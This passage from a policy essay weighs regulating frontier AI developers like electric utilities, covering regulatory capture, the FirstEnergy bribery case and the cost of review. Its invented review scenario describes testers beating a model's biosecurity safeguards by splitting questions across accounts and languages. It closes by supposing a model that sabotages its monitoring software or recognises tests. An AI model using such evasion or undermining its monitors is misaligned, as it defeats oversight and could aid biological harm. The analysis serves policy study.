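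That figure was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman explains in *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (Chicago Booth Review, 1993) that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulated states and used the wrong kind of logarithm. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter, though the estimate is still statistically weak. Meanwhile, the original result had prompted many similar studies, and by the 1970s many economists believed that regulators mostly served the companies they regulated.

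The comparison was also flawed because, in states without a commission, cities still regulated power companies through franchises, which were contracts to use the streets on agreed terms. *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the first states to create commissions already had low prices. He also found that those prices then fell more slowly than prices elsewhere, which suggested that the commissions were protecting the companies. Later researchers offered an explanation more favorable to the commissions. City officials had sometimes threatened to let in competitors unless a company paid bribes, so investors may have wanted a state commission's protection, and somewhat higher prices, before they would pay for new plants.

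Both explanations predict higher prices, so Lyon and Wilson looked at investment. If commissions protected investors from corrupt cities, companies should have built more. If commissions let companies exploit their monopolies, the companies should have sold less electricity at higher prices and needed fewer plants. Census data from 1902 to 1937 show that investment fell substantially after states took over regulation, which supports the monopoly explanation.

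These studies compare whole systems of regulation, so they can't show whether discovery or a consumer advocate helped. The best evidence on a single tool is still Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller's comparison of states with and without advocates, which covers all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. An advocate has no vote and can influence a commission only by giving it information, so the lower returns in states with advocates suggest that an opponent's evidence changes decisions.

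Even so, commissions seem to have set the return allowed to shareholders, the most disputed number in a rate case, too high for decades. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) compared allowed returns with estimates of what investors required. Over three decades, the allowed returns were one to five percentage points higher. This cost customers an average of about $7 billion a year, with estimates ranging from $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the method. Commissions also tended to round the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

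Hidden information can't explain much of this, because anyone can look up the bond yields and share prices that go into the estimates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis point to other causes, including commissions' shortage of financial expertise and companies' control over timing. Companies file a new case sooner when capital becomes more expensive, but put off filing and keep the old return when it becomes cheaper. Commissions that fully litigated a case tended to approve lower returns than those that didn't, though the cases may have differed in other ways.

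The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Evidence from an opponent can improve a decision, but if companies choose when the process starts, it can favour them for a very long time. An AI regulator should open some of its reviews on its own fixed schedule.

### Whether the same reasons hold for AI

Some writers think AI and electricity are alike enough to regulate in the same way. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* argues that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, share characteristics with electric infrastructure. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, uses the comparison to make the narrower point that governments give everything built on electricity a safe foundation by regulating both electricity and the appliances that run on it. For AI, Hadfield proposes a national register in which developers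 would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested a model and what they know about its risks. The proposal does not involve prices.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer to learn from insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly and the law regulates the company that sells them. They think the main task of frontier AI regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Their position is therefore closer to the utility model than it sounds, since a utility commission also regulates a company as a whole and spends most of its effort gathering information.

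Dickinson opposes laws specific to AI, arguing that general laws on fraud, contracts and injury already apply and that the largest technology companies would shape any special rules to suit themselves. The rules would also go out of date, because amending them is slow and legally risky for agencies. Commissions partly avoid the problem of outdated rules by deciding each case on its evidence instead of trying to write every answer into a rule, but the warning about large companies' influence is harder to answer.

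Whether the utility experience carries over to frontier AI depends more on whether the tools would work for the same reasons than on a general resemblance between the industries. A utility answers a commission's questions because it wants a price increase and will be back for another in a few years. Frontier developers don't yet need anything from an American regulator before a release, but a legislature could change that. Developers would then come back even more often than utilities do.

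It would be harder to find someone to challenge an AI developer than a power company. Industrial customers hire their own experts to fight a power company's prices because they have to pay those prices, whereas a developer's customers mostly want a more capable model that refuses fewer requests. If the model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Rival developers have a motive to find faults, but they would also like to see each other's secrets and keep common standards low. AI oversight would therefore need public funding for challengers even more than rate cases do.

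There is also less expertise outside the companies. Hadfield notes that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, and that patents disclose how many important inventions work, but that universities can't reproduce the largest AI models. This makes it hard to check claims about how a developer trained a model or what happens inside it. It matters much less for testing safeguards against misuse, because skilled outsiders can attack them through the interface customers use.

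### Where the industries differ

Five differences between utilities and frontier AI bear on the third premise. Each rules out some of what a state might do, but only the last could rule out nearly all of it.

| | Utilities | Frontier developers | What the difference rules out | What could still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed territory | Can move staff and computers | Duties that depend on where the developer works | Duties tied to sales in the state |
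| Pace | Years between cases | Weeks or months between releases | A full-length rate case for each release | Short reviews of one claim; yearly reviews of the company |
| Measurement | Settled accounting | Young evaluation methods | Contract menus for catastrophic risk | Discovery, sworn answers, common tests |
| Customers | Captive, and pay for the process | Can switch to a rival | Adding costs to a regulated price | A charge on every large developer |
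| Legal footing | Federal law leaves retail prices to states | Congress may override state laws | Compulsory state tools, if Congress does so | Federal versions of the same tools |

An AI developer can leave California and still serve customers there, unlike a power company, which can't move its wires to another state. Hadfield would therefore require a model to be registered before it is sold, and penalise businesses that buy an unregistered one, much as employers face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally take the job. A buyer's software might check the register each time it used the model, so officials could quickly stop most commercial use by suspending the registration. This would be hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded a model's weights. But developers that run models on their own servers have a strong reason to comply, because the market in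 California or New York is so large.

The pace of AI development is a greater difficulty. A utility commission's decision about a price may stay useful for years, while a decision about a model may be obsolete by the time the losing party has appealed. A review could stay useful longer if it covered things that change slowly, such as how a developer chooses its testers and who has the authority to stop a release. For an individual model, officials would have to check only one or two important claims.

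AI developers don't yet have settled ways of counting even simple quantities. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws depends on a count of training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that count should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or the computing lost when a training run failed and had to restart. Utility regulators answered similar questions by writing uniform accounting rules, and AI regulators could do the same.

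A fixed threshold for training compute also gets cheaper to cross over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A small office could eventually have to watch far more developers than the law's drafters expected. This is less of a problem for the heavier duties, because the states also apply a separate revenue test to them.

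Competition among AI developers affects who should pay for challengers and who should read confidential filings. If only one developer had to pay, it might lose customers to its rivals, so the charge should fall on every large developer that sells in the state. Because a leaked training method could help a rival catch up, the outside experts who read confidential filings shouldn't work for another developer.

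### What preemption could take away

Since 1935, the Federal Power Act has given a federal commission authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and left retail prices to the states. Federal and state regulators still argue about the boundary, but nobody doubts that a state may hold a rate case. States have no comparable guarantee that they may regulate AI.

Federal law can preempt, or override, a state law if Congress says so, if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state but can't repeal the state's law, so the wording of a statute such as the FRONTIER Act matters more than any executive order so far. The Act's original preemption clause would have left a state office very little to ask about. A federal minimum standard would instead let states keep their duties and add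 to them.

There are good arguments for federal control. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if states count training computation differently, the same model could be covered by the law in one state but not in another. *Boiler Wrecks* reviews steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 and food laws of 1906, which it classes as having failed to prevent the harms they addressed. It concludes that such regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, centralised oversight and ways to adapt as the technology changes. One federal body that could compel evidence would probably do better than three small state offices.

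Oversight would suffer if Congress removed the states' powers and replaced them with publication and voluntary testing. States would probably still have their general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which California is using against OpenAI. They could also ask for evidence about a model before buying it for their own agencies, though courts have struck down state purchasing rules meant to regulate companies' conduct elsewhere. Neither would give officials a regular way to question developers before something went wrong.

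### Whether a regulator acts on what it learns

Georgia's commissioners heard warnings about the Vogtle reactors for years and let construction continue. They had some defensible reasons, but regulators may also disregard evidence because the industry they oversee has captured them. Capture can involve bribery, but it can also come from dependence, without any corrupt bargain. Commissioners may rely on a company for information, on the industry for their next jobs, or on the support of politicians who take the company's donations. Officials may also share the company's outlook and sincerely find its arguments more convincing than they are.

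In the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023), Heern, a researcher who studied commissioners' careers, acknowledges that working for a utility can give a regulator useful expertise. But Heern also cites studies in which commissioners who came from utilities and fossil fuel companies made more decisions that benefited the industry. An AI office couldn't easily avoid this risk by refusing to hire developers' former employees, because that would exclude many people who know how to judge a safety test. It could at least require those employees to sell their shares in the developers.

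### The FirstEnergy scandal

FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, agreed in July 2021 to pay a $230 million penalty. It admitted that it had paid two public officials for favours on company priorities, including a law to support nuclear plants, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*.

According to the *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement*, a FirstEnergy subsidiary paid more than $59 million between 2017 and March 2020 to a non-profit controlled by the state legislator who became Speaker of the Ohio House in 2019. Paying through non-profits hid the source of the money from the public. In January 2019, FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million for the benefit of Sam Randazzo, a lawyer. That April, he became chairman of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which regulated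 FirstEnergy's local utilities.

Before that, Randazzo had been general counsel to a group of industrial customers whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. Commissions count on large customers to challenge a utility's case, but this group's lawyer was getting money from the utility. From 2010 to January 2019, FirstEnergy paid more than $22 million to companies that Randazzo owned.

A federal criminal investigation revealed all of this, rather than the commission's ordinary procedures. The commission has since found that, in a 2015 proceeding, FirstEnergy's utilities failed to produce a side agreement with the industrial group Industrial Energy Users-Ohio. It fined them $18.93 million for that (PUCO, 2025). Without the agreement, the other parties couldn't judge how independent the group was.

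Randazzo pleaded not guilty to criminal charges and died before trial. Two former FirstEnergy executives, Charles Jones and Michael Dowling, went on trial in Ohio, but the jury deadlocked in March 2026. The two men, who are presumed innocent, were indicted again in June, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Former FirstEnergy Executives Reindicted on Public Corruption Charges* (2026).

### What legal donations buy

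A single scandal doesn't show how common capture is. Van Orden (2023), in *Power Play*, measured the effect of legal campaign donations by electric companies. Until 2005, a federal law stopped many of these companies from giving company money to political campaigns. Its repeal made such donations legal in 30 states, while the other 20 kept their own bans. Van Orden compared the two groups by how much commissions changed the returns they allowed shareholders.

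Commissions in the 30 states then allowed returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have, with the other 20 states as the baseline. That was worth roughly $4 million a year to each utility. Each utility's donations rose by only about $46,000 a year, so the extra profit was more than 80 times the extra donations.

The effect was strongest in states that put no limit on corporate donations and in states where legislators help choose the commissioners. This suggests that the companies influenced commissions through the commissioners' dependence on politicians rather than through bribery. Van Orden's method rules out lasting differences between the two groups of states as an explanation, but not other changes that may have happened around 2006. For instance, the same repeal led to a wave of mergers, though the result held up when Van Orden compared utilities with the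 same parent company. Van Orden also cites a study of insurance companies that found no similar benefit from looser donation rules. So the finding is fairly good evidence about electricity, and it gives reason for concern about AI without predicting that the same thing will happen there.

Capture would also be harder to detect in an AI office. A researcher can compare the returns that 50 state commissions allow utilities to earn, but nobody has a similar measure of how leniently officials read a safety report.

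### Whether open records and opponents help

Defenders of the utility process reply that it makes capture harder. Lyon and Wilson note that state commissions promised more public deliberation and better records than city franchises had, which could strengthen customers' groups and make bribes harder to hide. But they also note that the process may have made capture easier, because companies could hire such good lawyers and accountants that opponents and regulators were "outgunned".

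The events in Ohio support the defenders only in part. Open records and a permanent consumer advocate didn't prevent or expose the payments. But once prosecutors had exposed them, the advocate could use the evidence to seek money for customers. In November 2025 the commission ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay about $250.7 million. About $187 million of this was for customers, most of it calculated as triple the roughly $60 million FirstEnergy had spent to promote the nuclear law. News From The States reported that the advocate had wanted the utilities to return all of a charge that had raised about $460 million. In January 2026 the commission approved a settlement that returns about $280 million, according to the advocate's own account, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers* (2026).

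An AI office could take some inexpensive precautions. It could require every challenger and expert to disclose payments from developers, and require parties to file any private agreements among themselves. It should also publish reasons for its decisions. Officials will find it harder to ignore a serious flaw if a challenger has documented it and they must explain publicly why it doesn't matter. Confidential reviews lose much of this protection, even when the officials are honest.

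### A safety claim in 60 days

Suppose a state gives an office of ten people the power to delay a model's general release for 60 days and then refuse or limit that release. A developer wants to release a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and claims its safeguards will prevent this. One official will decide the case with one adviser's help. The other eight investigate and may not discuss the merits with those two in private.

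The costs, dates and test results here are all invented for illustration.

| Step | Days | Outside cost | What it could settle | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 1–5 | None | Which model and safeguards the claim covers | A claim too vague to test |
| Questions | 6–20 | None | Which tests the developer ran | Records that nobody kept |
| Outside expert | 10–35 | $120,000 | Whether the developer's results hold up | Attacks the developer never tried |
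| Challenger | 15–45 | $250,000 | Whether a particular attack works | What it means if every attack fails |
| Repair and re-check | 46–53 | $50,000 | Whether the repair stops that attack | Whether it stops the next one |
| Decision | 54–60 | None | Whether the developer proved its claim | How much risk is acceptable |

If the case took half of everyone's time and each employee cost $250,000 a year, staff would add about $205,000. Computing and a secure reading room might add $75,000, which would bring the total to $700,000.

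The developer first has to make a claim that could turn out to be false, so it can't just say "Our safeguards are robust." It might claim that a skilled tester with 40 hours will get useful answers to no more than 5 of 50 questions about growing the virus. A staff lawyer checks the release records and finds that the developer tested an earlier version of the model. The office sends the filing back, and the 60 days start only when the developer files results for the right version. If the developer planned to let anyone download the weights, the case could end here, because users could remove the safeguards.

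Staff then ask for every test of these safeguards, including abandoned ones. The developer's response shows that all 12 of its testers worked in English. In an earlier test that the filing left out, one tester had obtained 20 useful answers by splitting each question among several accounts. The developer says it has fixed that weakness. If it can't produce evidence of the fix, the weakness counts against it.

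The office's outside expert, a virologist, repeats a sample of the tests and gets similar results. The expert also reads the model's answers to judge whether they would help a novice. The developer's virologist disagrees about two of them. Resolving the disagreement could take much of the remaining time, but the official only needs to do so if the total is close to five.

The challenger reads the same documents under a protective order and decides to try split questions in other languages. By day 38 it has useful answers to 17 of the 50 questions, and a second team gets nearly the same result. The official can conclude that the claim is false without knowing how the model works. Whether the model recognised the test doesn't matter, since it gave the answers anyway.

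A developer could repair such a flaw quickly, as OpenAI did within days of SecureBio's report. The second team confirms that the attack no longer works. What nobody can confirm is that no other attack will. Even if there were time for 20 more testers to spend 40 hours each on the repaired model, and all of them failed, the result would be weak evidence. If a share *p* of comparable attackers could succeed, the chance that 20 independent testers would all fail is

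(1 − *p*)²⁰.

That chance is still 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. So the test couldn't rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that roughly one in seven skilled attackers would get through. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, 299 testers would all have to fail. At $10,000 each, they would cost about $3 million, and the office would never find that many in time. Real attackers can also work for months and share what they learn.

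The developer's first claim was false, and its repaired safeguards have survived a few days of testing. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, it would be denied approval. But if the official demanded near-certainty, every capable model would fail. A limited approval would be more sensible. The developer could release the model with all detailed virology blocked, open that subject only to laboratories it has checked, report successful attacks every week, and return for another test after 90 days. Experts can't decide for the public how much risk is acceptable, so the legislature should set at least a rough standard in advance.

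At this pace the office could run two cases at once and finish 12 a year for $8.4 million, or about 0.008 percent of the combined revenue of the five developers in the earlier assessment example. But that would leave no staff to read incident reports or write rules, so eight a year is more realistic.

The office would find some claims much harder to verify. If the developer claimed that its model would never sabotage the software that monitors it, staff could check the filing and ask their questions in the same way. But if the challenger's tests found no sabotage, the model might be trustworthy or might have recognised the tests. In sixty days the office could learn what the developer had tried, but probably not whether its claim was true.
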